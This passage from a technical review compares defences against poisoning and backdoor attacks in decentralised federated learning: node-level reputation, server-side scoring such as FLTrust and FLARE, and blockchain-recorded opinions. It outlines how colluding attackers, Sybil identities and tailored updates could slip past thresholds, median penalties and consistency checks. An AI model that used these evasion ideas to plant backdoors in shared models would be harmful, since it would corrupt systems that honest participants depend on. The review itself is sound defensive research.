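None of the 13 defences kept IBA below 67% on CIFAR-10. ABALANCE is Bouchiha and colleagues' version of BALANCE that sets its tolerance from the distances to the models a node receives. It was one of the two most consistent defences across all the main tests, but did worse than BALANCE against IBA on CIFAR-10. UBAR gave protection on skewed traffic signs, but accuracy at its worst node was 83%, compared with 93% for ABALANCE.

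The two studies seem to disagree about data skew. In Bouchiha and colleagues' tests, skew made all three main attacks more successful, and IBA's average success rate rose from 57% to 74%. CACTUS became less successful, with its rate falling from 51% to 11% on speech at α = 0.1. But ordinary accuracy also fell in that test, from 96% to 65%, so the nodes were learning everything less well, including the backdoor. Moderate skew may mainly help an attacker hide, while severe skew may also stop its backdoor from spreading.

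Two studies also report very different results for a ring. In Feng and Stiller's tests, CACTUS averaged 15% in a ring and 51% in a full mesh. Bouchiha and colleagues used a different attack on activity data without a defence, and its success rate peaked at 98% in a ring, the highest of six topologies. Part of the difference is probably that Feng and Stiller average over all honest nodes, while Bouchiha and colleagues report the worst one. Tests should report both figures, because an attacker in a ring can badly affect its two neighbours while distant nodes remain almost untouched. Biswas and colleagues saw the same effect with one attacker among 16 nodes, where the success rate was above 60% on average and above 80% for the attacker's direct neighbours.

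The number of attackers and the size of the network can greatly change the result. Across the nine rules, CACTUS had a 1% success rate on speech with one attacker among ten nodes, 51% with three and 82% with five. With 30% attackers in a network of 50 nodes, the rate fell to 6%. Large networks are not necessarily safe, though, since the rate on the malware data still reached 30% at that size.

Neither study tested RepuNet or DMTT, so their resistance to these attacks is unknown. CACTUS got past the median on speech, so its models can't have been extreme in most parameters. But Krum, which compares whole models, stopped it, so the models still differed enough for some distance measures to detect. A reputation score that collected this evidence over several rounds might help, provided honest nodes with unusual data didn't produce the same evidence.

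### How often honest models are rejected

A defence can stop nearly every attack by rejecting nearly everything. Biswas and colleagues measured this directly with ARGUS, which combines backdoor detection with a record for each neighbour:

1. For each model it receives, a node searches for a small image pattern that makes the model predict a particular class. If the pattern works too often on the node's validation images, the node flags the model.
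2. The node asks the sender's other neighbours which patterns they found. It rejects the model only if enough of them report a similar one. A real trigger should produce similar patterns at different nodes, while false alarms caused by unusual data should look random.
3. After several confirmed rejections in a row, the node treats the neighbour as suspect and stops using its models. If more rejections follow within a set number of rounds, it excludes the neighbour permanently.

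The test used 16 nodes with three neighbours each, two attackers and three seeds. The attackers knew the defence, so they vouched for each other and reported random patterns to incriminate honest nodes. These are the results on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.25:

| Defence | Ordinary accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 48.4% | 0.1% |
| ARGUS | 45.6% | 6.9% |
| Multi-Krum | 41.5% | 17.8% |
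| ARGUS without the check by neighbours | about 35% | near 0% |
| None | 35.3% | 78.0% |

Without the check by neighbours, nodes rejected 82% of all models. That stopped the backdoor, but ordinary accuracy was no better than with no defence. With the check, the rejection rate fell to 14%, about the same as the oracle's. The feedback helped here because nodes shared patterns that others could compare with their own, and such patterns are harder to fake than a score alone.

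ARGUS has a narrower purpose than a general reputation mechanism. It looks for small patches in images, so it isn't designed to find triggers such as a cough or a pair of sunglasses. It also needs enough honest neighbours around each sender to confirm a real trigger.

On CIFAR-10, ARGUS wrongly rejected 1.1% of honest models and accepted 20% of malicious ones. Because the 1.1% is an average, one node could still be seriously harmed. If there were 14 equally connected honest nodes and all the wrong rejections fell on one of them, its neighbours would reject about 15% of its models. A test of any reputation mechanism should therefore report the rejection rate for each honest node, along with how unusual that node's data is.

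## Compared with a score kept by a server

In federated learning with a server, each participant, or client, sends the server an update, which is the change that training made to its model. The server scores the updates and combines them, so clients don't have to score one another. This is simpler than scoring at every node, but every client depends on the server's scores.

### How a server scores clients

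Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give the server a small set of trustworthy examples, called the root dataset. By default it holds 100 examples. In each round, the server takes four steps:

1. It trains the current model on the root dataset, which gives its own update, g₀.
2. It gives each client's update g_i a trust score, TS_i = max(cos(g_i, g₀), 0).
3. It rescales each client's update to the length of g₀.
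4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score.

The combined update is therefore:

g = Σ TS_i × (‖g₀‖ / ‖g_i‖) × g_i / Σ TS_i

Suppose g₀ is (3, 4) and three clients send updates:

| Client | Update | Cosine | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.96 | (4, 3) |
| E | (−30, −40) | −1.00 | 0 | (−3, −4) |
| F | (0, 500) | 0.80 | 0.80 | (0, 5) |

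The result is (2.2, 3.9), which is close to the server's own update even though F's was a hundred times too long.

FLTrust's error on CIFAR-10 was at most 20% under each of five attacks, including one designed to target it, when 20 of the 100 clients were attackers. Plain averaging had an error of 16% without attackers. FLTrust still needed the clients' data, since a model trained only on the root dataset had an error of 21% on handwritten digits, compared with 5% for FLTrust.

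FLTrust calculates its scores afresh each round, so they are not reputations in the strict sense. *FLARE* adds a memory. In its experiments, the server selects 10 of 100 clients per round and gives each one three scores:

- **Consistency:** the cosine similarity between the client's update and a running average of its earlier ones, smoothed over rounds
- **Anomaly:** 1.0 if the update is within 2.5 standardised units of the round's average, and exponentially less beyond that
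- **Behaviour over time:** how often the client takes part and how steady its response times are

The client's reputation is a weighted sum of the three. A score gets more weight if it varies widely between clients and clearly separates those already under suspicion from the rest. The server then compares each reputation with a threshold that changes during training:

Θ = 0.5 + 0.4 × convergence − 0.5 × share of suspicious clients

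It excludes clients below Θ/2 and reduces the weight of those between Θ/2 and Θ. With convergence at 0.5, Θ is 0.70 if no clients are suspicious and 0.55 if 30% are. The lower threshold protects honest clients from excessive filtering during an attack, but an attacker could use a few crude malicious clients to lower it and help subtler ones pass.

The anomaly formula is also flawed because it adds up the deviations of all parameters instead of averaging them. An honest client with an 11.2-million-parameter model would have a distance of about 3,300. The software presumably corrects for the number of parameters, but if it takes the average and spread from the same ten updates, two attackers that send an identical extreme update would each have a distance of only about 2 and get a perfect anomaly score.

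When attackers sent random noise, *FLARE* reached 92.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 5% attackers and 85.1% with 30%. It did much worse against colluding attackers that kept their updates within the normal spread, with a reported accuracy of 29.3% at 20% attackers. The same digits appear as an F1 score in another table, so one of the figures may be a copying error. But the model's loss was also more than twice its level without an attack, so the defence clearly failed. The abstract still lists this attack among those *FLARE* withstands.

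*Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* bases reputation on agreement with a robust filter, so it needs no trusted data. The server first averages each update with its nearest neighbours, giving more weight to clients with better reputations, and then uses Multi-Krum to select the updates to keep. With six attackers among 20 clients, the system caught at least 96% of malicious updates. It also rejected 22% to 26% of honest updates in the backdoor tests, but almost none when the attack aimed to lower general accuracy.

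Reputation added little, since the filter had nearly identical detection and false-alarm rates without it. Honest clients ended with reputations of about 0.8 and attackers with reputations below 0.1. But the simulation gave every honest client the same chance of rejection, so these results can't show whether the filter repeatedly rejects the same client because its data is rare.

*Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (Sheikhi, Kostakos and Loven, 2025) reports a larger benefit from memory. The server measures each update's distance from the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all updates, and combines this with the client's reputation. On 5G network data, accuracy was 98.7% with both parts, 84.8% with the distance test alone and 78.5% with reputation alone. Bulyan, a robust rule without memory, reached 96.2%, so much of the apparent benefit of reputation may come from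 compensating for a weak distance test.

### What the server and the nodes can see

In most of Cao and colleagues' experiments, the server compared updates from 100 clients in every round. A DFL node with five neighbours compares only five models, and by chance many of those neighbours may be attackers. If 30% of nodes are attackers and links are random, the chance that at least three of a node's five neighbours are malicious is about 16%. In a network of 100 nodes, about 11 of the 70 honest nodes would have mostly malicious neighbours.

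This disadvantage disappears when every node receives every model. *Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?* (2023) reports tests in which robust rules gave almost the same accuracy at a server as in a full mesh. *DART* (2024) also reports similar losses under poisoning for these two arrangements, and greater vulnerability in rings and stars. Having few neighbours therefore seems to matter more than lacking a server.

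A DFL node can gather evidence about each neighbour much faster than a server can about each client, though the node observes fewer participants. *FLARE* selects 10 of 100 clients per round, so its server receives about 20 updates from an average client over 200 rounds. A DFL node that exchanges models with the same neighbour every round receives 200 from that neighbour.

The server also applies one standard to every participant. This suits a single shared model if the server's reference data is representative. When Cao and colleagues drew 60% of FLTrust's reference data from one class, its worst error on CIFAR-10 rose from 20% to 68%. At 80%, the error was 90% even without attackers, which is no better than guessing.

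A DFL node that judges its neighbours with its own data uses that data much as a server uses a root dataset. If the node has mostly pictures of cats but needs a model that recognises all ten classes, it will be a poor judge. If it only needs to recognise what appears in its own pictures, the same data may make it a better judge than the server.

Two nodes with different data can rightly give the same neighbour different scores, but a server that keeps one score per client can't record both. Jia and colleagues keep separate reputations for different subjects, such as images and language, but that doesn't help when both nodes work on the same task.

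A server that reads every update also has access to information about every client's data. *FLARE* limits this by having clients add noise to their updates before sending them, so the server has to distinguish malicious changes from privacy noise. Removing the noise reportedly lowered accuracy by an average of 1.8 percentage points. Less noise would normally raise accuracy, so this result is weak evidence that adding noise for privacy doesn't reduce accuracy. In DFL, only a node's neighbours receive its model, but in a full mesh every other node is a neighbour.

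### Traffic and computation

Suppose 100 nodes train a 45-megabyte model, about the size of the ResNet-18 that Jia and colleagues used. With a server, each client uploads one update and downloads one model per round. In DFL, each node sends its model over every outgoing link. The last column counts data sent and received, assuming each DFL node has as many incoming links as outgoing ones.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Total traffic per round | Traffic at the busiest machine |
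|---|---|---|---|
| Server | 100 × 2 × 45 MB | 9 GB | 9 GB |
| Five outgoing links per node | 100 × 5 × 45 MB | 22.5 GB | 0.45 GB |
| Full mesh | 100 × 99 × 45 MB | 446 GB | 8.9 GB |

The five-link network moves two and a half times as much data as the server arrangement, but no machine handles more than a twentieth of what the server does. In a full mesh, every node handles almost as much data as the server. At 100 megabits per second, a node needs 3.6 seconds to send its model to a server, 18 seconds to send it to five neighbours, and about six minutes to send it to 99.

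Nearly all this extra traffic comes from exchanging models without a server, so it would remain even if the nodes kept no scores. A node that scores its neighbours from models it has already received adds no traffic. Sharing scores adds little. Jia and colleagues estimate 2.5 MB per node over 100 rounds, but this includes only the 128-byte lists of scores that nodes attach to other messages. If three evaluators had to download each update just to test it, 100 updates would add 13.5 GB per round before compression.

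A node can reduce traffic by screening models before it downloads them. Rangwala, Azzedin and colleagues (2025), in *Screen Before You Fetch*, have each node first send a sketch, a short numerical summary of its model. The receiver compares the sketches and downloads full models only from neighbours that pass. A sketch hides most of the parameters, so an attacker could try to make a bad model look normal. Three rules counter this:

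- The sender must commit to its model before the nodes draw the random seed for the sketch.
- The receiver checks every full model it downloads.
- The receiver bans any neighbour whose model doesn't match its sketch.

Under attack, the method moved 70% as much data as exchanging all models in full, and its computation took less than 1.7% of each round's time. Its test error stayed within 0.003 of the error from the same filter without sketches. In the five-link example, an equal saving would reduce traffic from 22.5 to 15.8 GB. The saving comes from models that nodes reject, so a network where every model passes would save little or nothing. Sketches would also let A keep collecting evidence about a distrusted neighbour without downloading its full model every time.

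Computation follows a similar pattern. Suppose a judge tests each model on 300 examples:

| Arrangement | Models tested per round | Total forward passes | Passes at the busiest machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | 100 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Five neighbours per node | 500 | 150,000 | 1,500 |
| Full mesh | 9,900 | 2,970,000 | 29,700 |

Local scoring repeats work because several nodes test the same model, each on its own data. Some of this repetition is useful, since the tests can produce different but equally valid results. But it also uses processor time and battery power, which may be limited on the nodes' devices.

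FLTrust's server trains once on the root dataset and then calculates one cosine similarity per update, so it doesn't need to test each client's model. In the *FLARE* experiments on CIFAR-10, aggregation took 36 to 40 seconds in total over 200 rounds, or about 0.2 seconds per round. A DFL node that compares only parameters would also need little computation.

The storage needed depends on what the mechanism records. A reputation takes up a few bytes, but the consistency score in *FLARE* requires a running average of each client's updates. With a 45 MB model and 100 clients, these averages take up 4.5 GB. A DFL node using the same score would need 225 MB for five neighbours, which could still be too much for a small sensor.

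Nodes that train a single shared model also spend time voting on it. In Jia and colleagues' deployment, a vote took 2.3 seconds and a training round 18.4 seconds within one cloud provider. Across several providers, a vote took 4.2 seconds and a round 31.7 seconds.

### When the judge fails

If the server crashes, all training stops until it recovers or another server takes over. A standby server can handle a crash, but it doesn't protect clients from an operator that treats them unfairly or an attacker who gains control of the scoring. Such an attacker could give every accomplice a perfect score or send all 100 clients a poisoned model.

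The server-based designs largely assume that the server is not malicious. Cao and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't control the server, and acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if someone poisons the root dataset. *FLARE* and *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* both assume a server that may be curious about clients' data but follows the protocol. Their accuracy figures therefore don't measure how the designs perform when the server is malicious.

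An honest server can also do widespread harm by mistake. If it filters out a hospital for having unusual patients, that hospital's data has no effect on the common model. In DFL, one neighbour might reject the hospital while another with similar patients accepts it. However, an operator can correct a server's mistake once for everyone, whereas in DFL each neighbour would have to correct its own record.

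When an attacker deceives one DFL node, the damage starts there and can spread, but other nodes have a chance to stop it. Suppose F shifts one of A's parameters by 10, and each of A's neighbours gives A's model a tenth of the weight in its own average. If the neighbours don't detect the error, the same parameter in their models shifts by 1 in the next round. If they do detect it, they may lower A's reputation even though A is honest.

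Local scoring removes the single machine on which every node depends, but it protects less well when the nodes share a flaw. If all 100 nodes run the same software with the same badly chosen threshold, an attacker can use one method to deceive many of them at once.

Moving only the scoring to the participants leaves much of the risk of relying on a central server. In Seidi, Roy and Das (2025), *Enhancing Federated Survival Analysis through Peer-Driven Client Reputation in Healthcare*, medical centres score one another by how much each centre's update improves their predictions, but a server still combines the updates. Seidi and colleagues describe a central server as a single point of failure and a bottleneck. Their design sends privacy-protected copies of the updates to the other centres and the originals to the server, so a malicious centre could send its peers a good update and the server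 a bad one, unless somebody checked that the two matched.

### Direct comparisons

The closest direct comparison is Jia and colleagues' test with 20% attackers. OpenCLAW-Nexus reached 72.6% accuracy and FLTrust reached 73.1%, a difference too small to show that either is better.

The result shows that a network can come close to a server's accuracy without giving one machine control, but its nodes still need common reference data. OpenCLAW-Nexus's public benchmark is 50 times the default size of FLTrust's root dataset. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that participants have to trust this benchmark and could tailor their updates to it if it is used repeatedly. The system also combines evaluators' votes into a shared verdict, so the test provides little evidence about nodes that score their neighbours independently.

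The *FLARE* experiments also include Marroqui Penalva and colleagues' RepuNet. On MNIST, *FLARE* was better than RepuNet at identifying attackers under all six attacks. But the experiments used a central server and 100 clients, so they compare two ways of calculating a score and don't measure the effect of where it is kept. Measuring that effect would require running the same scoring formula both at a server and at nodes with five neighbours each, with the same data and attackers.

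## Compared with a score recorded on a blockchain

Nodes can also record their scores on a ledger, which avoids depending on one server. Several machines, called validators, each keep a copy of the ledger and follow a common procedure to agree on new entries. On a blockchain, they add entries in blocks, and each block contains a short code, called a hash, calculated from the contents of the previous block. If someone altered an old entry, the hash of its block would no longer match the one stored in the next block.

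### What agreement does and does not secure

Suppose E tells B that F deserves a score of 0.9 and tells C that F deserves 0.1. If nodes send scores directly, B and C discover the contradiction only if they compare messages. With a ledger, E records one score that both can read and E can't secretly change later. The validators can also combine the scores by running a smart contract, a program stored on the ledger, so every node gets results from the same record and formula.

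Agreement on a score doesn't make it accurate. If E records 0.9 for a node it knows to be malicious, the ledger stores that false score. Honest nodes can also all make the same mistake as each other. If they all measured only cosine similarity, the ledger would record a unanimous perfect score for a model scaled up a hundredfold.

A blockchain doesn't improve the model by itself. *A Lifecycle Cost Analysis of Smart-Contract-Coordinated Federated Learning Marketplaces* (2026) compares training a small model with and without a blockchain. Final accuracy was between 98.82% and 98.85% in all three set-ups, and differences in training time were within normal variation. Any gain in accuracy has to come from the scores and how nodes use them.

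### The Zurich–Murcia system

The closest comparison with scores kept at the nodes comes from von der Assen, Hunkeler and colleagues (2024), in *Reputation System based on Distributed Ledger to Secure Decentralized Federated Learning*. The team, mainly from the universities of Zurich and Murcia, built its system on Fedstellar, the research platform that preceded the one used for RepuNet. A bachelor's thesis by Hunkeler (2024), *Distributed Ledger-based Gossiping for Decentralized Federated Learning*, describes the software in more detail. In each round, node A and the contract take these steps:

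1. A measures the cosine similarity between its own model and each model it receives, then cubes the result to get its opinion of the sender. A similarity of 0.95 becomes 0.86, while 0.5 becomes 0.13.
2. A sends its opinions to the contract and waits for the validators to add them to a block.
3. The contract averages the latest opinions about each node. It counts an opinion only if the two nodes have rated each other.
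4. The contract finds the median and standard deviation of these averages. If the standard deviation is at least 0.05, it penalises every node that is at least one standard deviation from the median. It divides that node's average by 4z², where z is the number of standard deviations.
5. The contract multiplies each neighbour's result by A's own latest opinion of that neighbour.
6. A averages the models, weighting each by its sender's share of the total reputation.

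Step 5, which appears in the thesis but not in the article's algorithm, closes a serious gap. The contract stores opinions but no hashes of the models, so F could send A a poisoned model and everyone else a good one. If eight nodes rated F at 0.85 and A rated it at 0.05, F's average would be 0.76. Step 5 multiplies this average by A's own opinion, which reduces it to 0.04.

The penalty in step 4 is less reliable. Suppose A to D have ordinary data, E is honest but has unusual data, and F sends poisoned models. The table shows their reputations before step 5, assuming the other nodes' averages don't change when F leaves.

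| Node | Average opinion | Reputation with F present | Reputation after F leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to D | 0.83 to 0.86 | 0.83 to 0.86 | 0.83 to 0.86 |
| E | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| F | 0.20 | 0.01 | – |

F makes the spread so wide that E is within one standard deviation of the median. Once F leaves, E becomes the outlier and loses over 95% of its reputation, although no attacker remains. The limit of 0.05 is meant to prevent such penalties, but Hunkeler found that the standard deviation often came close to that limit even when there were no attackers. Slightly more varied data could therefore trigger the penalty.

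### Poisoning and false opinions

Von der Assen and colleagues tested the system by training on MNIST for ten rounds with ten nodes in a full mesh. Attackers added random noise with a standard deviation of 10 to their models' parameters. Even when half the nodes were attackers, accuracy stayed high and was slightly better than Krum's. Without attackers, the system was also more accurate than both Krum and plain averaging.

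These results support the scoring rule but don't show how much the ledger itself helps. Measuring that would require a run in which each node used its own cubed similarities as weights without sharing them.

With four attackers, the recorded opinions split the nodes into two groups, each rating its own members highly and the other group poorly. The attackers rated one another even higher than the honest nodes rated one another. This is probably because each attacker averaged the models it received before adding new noise, so the attackers' models came to share much of the same accumulated noise. However, honest nodes partly accepted one attacker, and one honest node's model drifted towards the attackers' models.

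Pooling opinions helps when honest nodes are in the majority but can do harm otherwise. Suppose honest nodes rate one another at 0.8, attackers rate one another at 0.9, and all ratings between the groups are 0.1. The table shows the attackers' share of the weight that an honest node gives its neighbours.

| Attackers among ten nodes | Using only its own opinions | Using the contract's six steps |
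|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9% | 0.4% |
| 6 | 20% | 87% |

With six attackers, the median reflects their opinions, so the contract penalises the honest nodes. The contract therefore depends on von der Assen and colleagues' assumption that attackers are a minority.

They also tested false opinions by having two of the ten nodes record random values from round five, which disturbed every node's reputation. The contract then cut those two nodes' reputations to zero, and honest nodes stopped using their models. However, the false values stayed in the record and continued to make the scores less stable.

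Cosine similarity is symmetric, so if A and B compare the same two models, they should get the same answer. This lets the contract detect random values. It marks a node as malicious if the node's opinions differ too much, on average, from what its neighbours record about it.

Two colluding attackers could pass this check by giving each other the same high score. A liar might also avoid detection by targeting a single neighbour. If E recorded 0.1 for B while B recorded 0.85 for E, and E agreed with its eight other neighbours, the average difference would be only 0.08. Hunkeler doesn't give the threshold, so it is unclear whether the contract would detect this.

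The check also restricts which signals the nodes can use, because the contract could mistake honest disagreements about a model's performance for lies.

### Time and computing power

Recording an opinion on a blockchain takes longer than calculating a score locally, because A has to wait for a block. The interval between blocks is called the block time.

| Aggregation method | Average time |
|---|---|
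| Plain averaging | 0.03 seconds |
| Krum | 0.33 seconds |
| Ledger, block time of zero | 0.47 seconds |
| Ledger, block time of 12 seconds | 9.08 seconds |

With a block time of zero, the validators create a block for every transaction. This gives the shortest delay, but von der Assen and colleagues warn that it would probably make the ledger less secure. Twelve seconds is about the interval on Ethereum, the public blockchain whose software they used. The test simulated all the machines on one computer, so the figures leave out network delays. Hunkeler adds that transactions on Ethereum often wait several blocks.

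A nine-second delay would add about 60% to a 15-second round like those in RepuNet's tests, but it would hardly matter in a round that took an hour. Nodes might also avoid the wait by using the previous round's reputations while the validators process new opinions. But an attacker's first bad model would then still get the weight the attacker had earned earlier.

The ledger needed little computing power. Training took 97.2% to 99.8% of processor time, depending on the number of validators, and 85.5% to 95.0% of memory. The ledger's share would probably be even smaller with a larger model, because the ledger stores opinions rather than models.

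*Blockchain for Federated Learning in the Internet of Things* (Javed, Zeydan and colleagues, 2025) measured delays on a private version of the IOTA Tangle, a ledger that links transactions in a web instead of a single chain. With 20 simulated devices, transactions typically took 2 to 4 seconds to confirm. Some took 10 to 16 seconds because they just missed one of the checkpoints that the ledger issues about every ten seconds. Running for more rounds didn't increase the delays, but all the software ran on one computer.

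### Fees on a public ledger

Ethereum measures the work in a transaction in units called gas, which users pay for in its currency, ether. At April 2024 prices, von der Assen and colleagues estimated that a training run would cost $13 for three nodes and $79 for ten.

In a full mesh, every node rates every other, so the number of opinions recorded grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. Ten nodes record 90 opinions per round, and 100 nodes record 9,900. With five neighbours each, 100 nodes would record 500.

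The published fees look too low. At the prices used, $79 pays for about 783,000 gas. *Building on Ethereum in 2026* (2026), a guide from ethereum.org, gives 21,000 gas for a basic transfer, the minimum for any transaction, and about 1.2 million for deploying a simple token contract. According to the thesis, the run had five rounds, so ten nodes would have sent at least 50 transactions. These would need over a million gas, not including the gas for storing opinions or deploying the contract.

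The same amount of gas has since become about 1,160 times cheaper in dollars, because both the gas price and the price of ether have fallen. CoinLab's *Ethereum gas fees explained* (2026) gives a median gas price of 0.062 gwei on 26 November 2026, compared with 27.3 gwei in the Zurich–Murcia estimate. Ether has fallen from about $3,695 to $1,400, according to EconoTimes' *Ether’s $1,400 Snapshot Shows a Wide Gap From Its All-Time High* (2026).

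The table applies both sets of prices to three systems. *ChainLearn* (2026) records hospitals' training updates and calculates a weight for each hospital. *SettleFL* (2026) settles payments to participants and doesn't record reputations, but it shows how much a design can save by keeping most of the work off the blockchain.

| Record | Gas | April 2024 prices | Late 2026 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
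| Zurich–Murcia, three nodes, whole run | 129,000 (implied) | $13 | 1 cent |
| Zurich–Murcia, ten nodes, whole run | 783,000 (implied) | $79 | 7 cents |
| *ChainLearn*, three hospitals, one round | 901,265 | $91 | 8 cents |
| *SettleFL*, cheapest version, one round | 63,000 | $6 | 0.5 cents |

Even if the Zurich–Murcia run needed ten times the gas estimated from its fees, ten nodes would now pay less than a dollar in total. Cost is therefore a much weaker objection to a public ledger than in 2024, at least for small networks.

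The ethereum.org guide attributes the fall in fees to greater capacity and to rollups, which process transactions separately and post compressed data to the main network. Rollups now carry about 95% of Ethereum's transactions. Gas prices can still change quickly. The average was about 0.5 gwei in April 2026, eight times the November figure, and *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025) warns of increases of 10 to 100 times during congestion.

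A private ledger can avoid fees, but somebody has to run it. *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* proposes a separate blockchain with a fixed price of $0.0000027 per contributor. The paper acknowledges that running this blockchain requires recruiting validators, coordinating security updates and maintaining the machines. For a small group of nodes, that work could easily cost more than Ethereum's current fees.

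### Committees that check the models

The Zurich–Murcia contract records opinions but never examines a model. Zhang, Hua and Qian (2023), in *Secure Decentralized Learning with Blockchain*, add a committee of auditors that does. In their system, BDFL, nodes still exchange models directly with neighbours, and the process works as follows:

1. A rejects models from neighbours with low recorded reputations and asks the auditors to check the rest.
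2. The auditors measure each model's accuracy on a public validation dataset.
3. A contract discards results far from the majority and averages the others.
4. The contract compares this accuracy with the mean and standard deviation of recent results. If it is more than two standard deviations below the mean, the model fails and its sender's reputation is halved. If it is above the mean, the reputation rises by 0.01 for each standard deviation.
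5. At least two-thirds of the auditors must sign a result before it goes on the blockchain.

Auditors put up collateral, which they lose if they repeatedly submit wrong results. The design assumes that attackers control less than a third of the auditors. This protects the verdict from a few dishonest auditors, but the public validation dataset may represent some nodes poorly, which is also a weakness of OpenCLAW-Nexus's benchmark.

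In a simulated network of 100 nodes, 30% of them malicious, BDFL's accuracy was 0.7 percentage points below the attack-free level on MNIST and 2.5 points below it on CIFAR-10. Without reputation, accuracy was 10.3 and 19.2 points below that level, respectively. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare BDFL with a robust aggregation rule. They also simulated the reputation system, so the experiment gives no evidence about delays or fees on a real blockchain.

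Halving reputations worked well against an occasional attacker. One node attacked in only five of the first 90 rounds, but the system still expelled it after round 95.

The same rule may be too harsh on honest nodes once training levels off. If their accuracy follows a normal distribution around a stable mean, an honest model will fail about one check in 44 by chance. Gains would average only 0.004 per check, so an honest node's reputation would settle at around 0.35, below its starting value of 0.5. Honest nodes did reach high reputations in the experiment, perhaps because their accuracy was still improving and so tended to be above the recent average.

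The auditors also need to receive the models. If 100 nodes each sent a 45-megabyte model to ten auditors, this would add 45 gigabytes of traffic per round, twice as much as the nodes exchange in the five-link network described earlier.

Javed and colleagues assign the checking to a single component, the verifier, which updates each device's reputation by combining its old score with the accuracy of its latest model. A second component combines the models, giving more weight to devices with better reputations. The ledger stores the reputations and a hash of each model. The models themselves are stored elsewhere, which keeps the ledger small, and the hashes make later changes to a model detectable.

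However, a hash doesn't show whether the verifier judged the model correctly. If one organisation runs the verifier, participants must trust its verdicts much as they would trust a server's, although they can see how the recorded scores changed. Javed and colleagues tested the ledger's speed but not its resistance to attackers.

### Who controls the ledger

*Blockchain-Empowered Federated Learning* (Cai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes permissionless ledgers, which anyone can help run, from permissioned ones, which admit only approved machines. It also notes that many systems let only the more powerful nodes maintain the ledger. This is more efficient, but the other nodes then depend on a smaller group.

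The table compares who maintains the shared record, or reaches the shared decisions, and who controls admission.

| Design | Who maintains the record or decides | Who admits participants |
|---|---|---|
| Zurich–Murcia, von der Assen and colleagues | Three validators chosen at set-up | A component called the Oracle, without checking identity |
| BDFL, Zhang and colleagues | The blockchain's validators and a committee of auditors | Auditors register nodes; anyone with access and collateral can become an auditor |
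| Private IOTA ledger, Javed and colleagues | Two ledger nodes and a coordinator in the test | The ledger's operator |
| OpenCLAW-Nexus, Jia and colleagues | The nodes themselves, by voting | Open, with a waiting period for some tasks |

In the Zurich–Murcia system, the Oracle deploys the contract and gives nodes the funds they need to use it. Von der Assen and colleagues acknowledge that participants have to trust the Oracle during set-up, though it plays no active part in training. The prototype's deployment software also generates the validators' private keys, so anyone who controlled that software could impersonate every validator. The researchers describe this key management as suitable only for experiments. In a real deployment, validators run by different organisations would need to create their own keys.

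Standard Byzantine fault-tolerant agreement works only if fewer than a third of validators are faulty, so it needs at least four to withstand one that behaves arbitrarily. The test ledgers had fewer than four. Adding validators improves resilience, but Cai and colleagues note that committee voting can require a lot of communication in large networks.

A ledger doesn't stop Sybil attacks unless somebody controls who can join. The Zurich–Murcia prototype lets any node join, so one attacker could create enough identities to outnumber the honest nodes and control the median.

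In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) tested a solution in which a trusted body, such as a licensing board, gives each hospital a digital credential, and a contract accepts updates only from hospitals that have one. The contract blocked every unauthorised update, and the model performed as well as it did without an attack even when 60% of identities were Sybils. Robust aggregation alone failed when half the participants were Sybils that trained on real records with reversed labels.

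The credentials didn't stop approved hospitals from poisoning their own updates. Combining them with a median rule protected against both attacks. Checking credentials added about 1% to training time on a local ledger. Tertulino and colleagues found the fees impractical on a public main network but affordable on a rollup, though this depends heavily on the price of gas.

The system still relies on an honest central aggregator to combine updates. In DFL, each node could check its neighbours' credentials itself, without a ledger. A shared record would mainly help when the licensing board withdraws a credential, since every node could see the change.

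OpenCLAW-Nexus falls between a ledger and separate local scores because it has no blockchain, but its nodes still have to wait for votes. A vote across several cloud providers took slightly longer than a typical confirmation on Javed and colleagues' private ledger, although their test had no real network delays. The test with 300 Sybils showed that false identities are still a problem without a blockchain. A node that uses only its own scores avoids the wait and the risk of being outvoted, but it can't draw on other nodes' experience.
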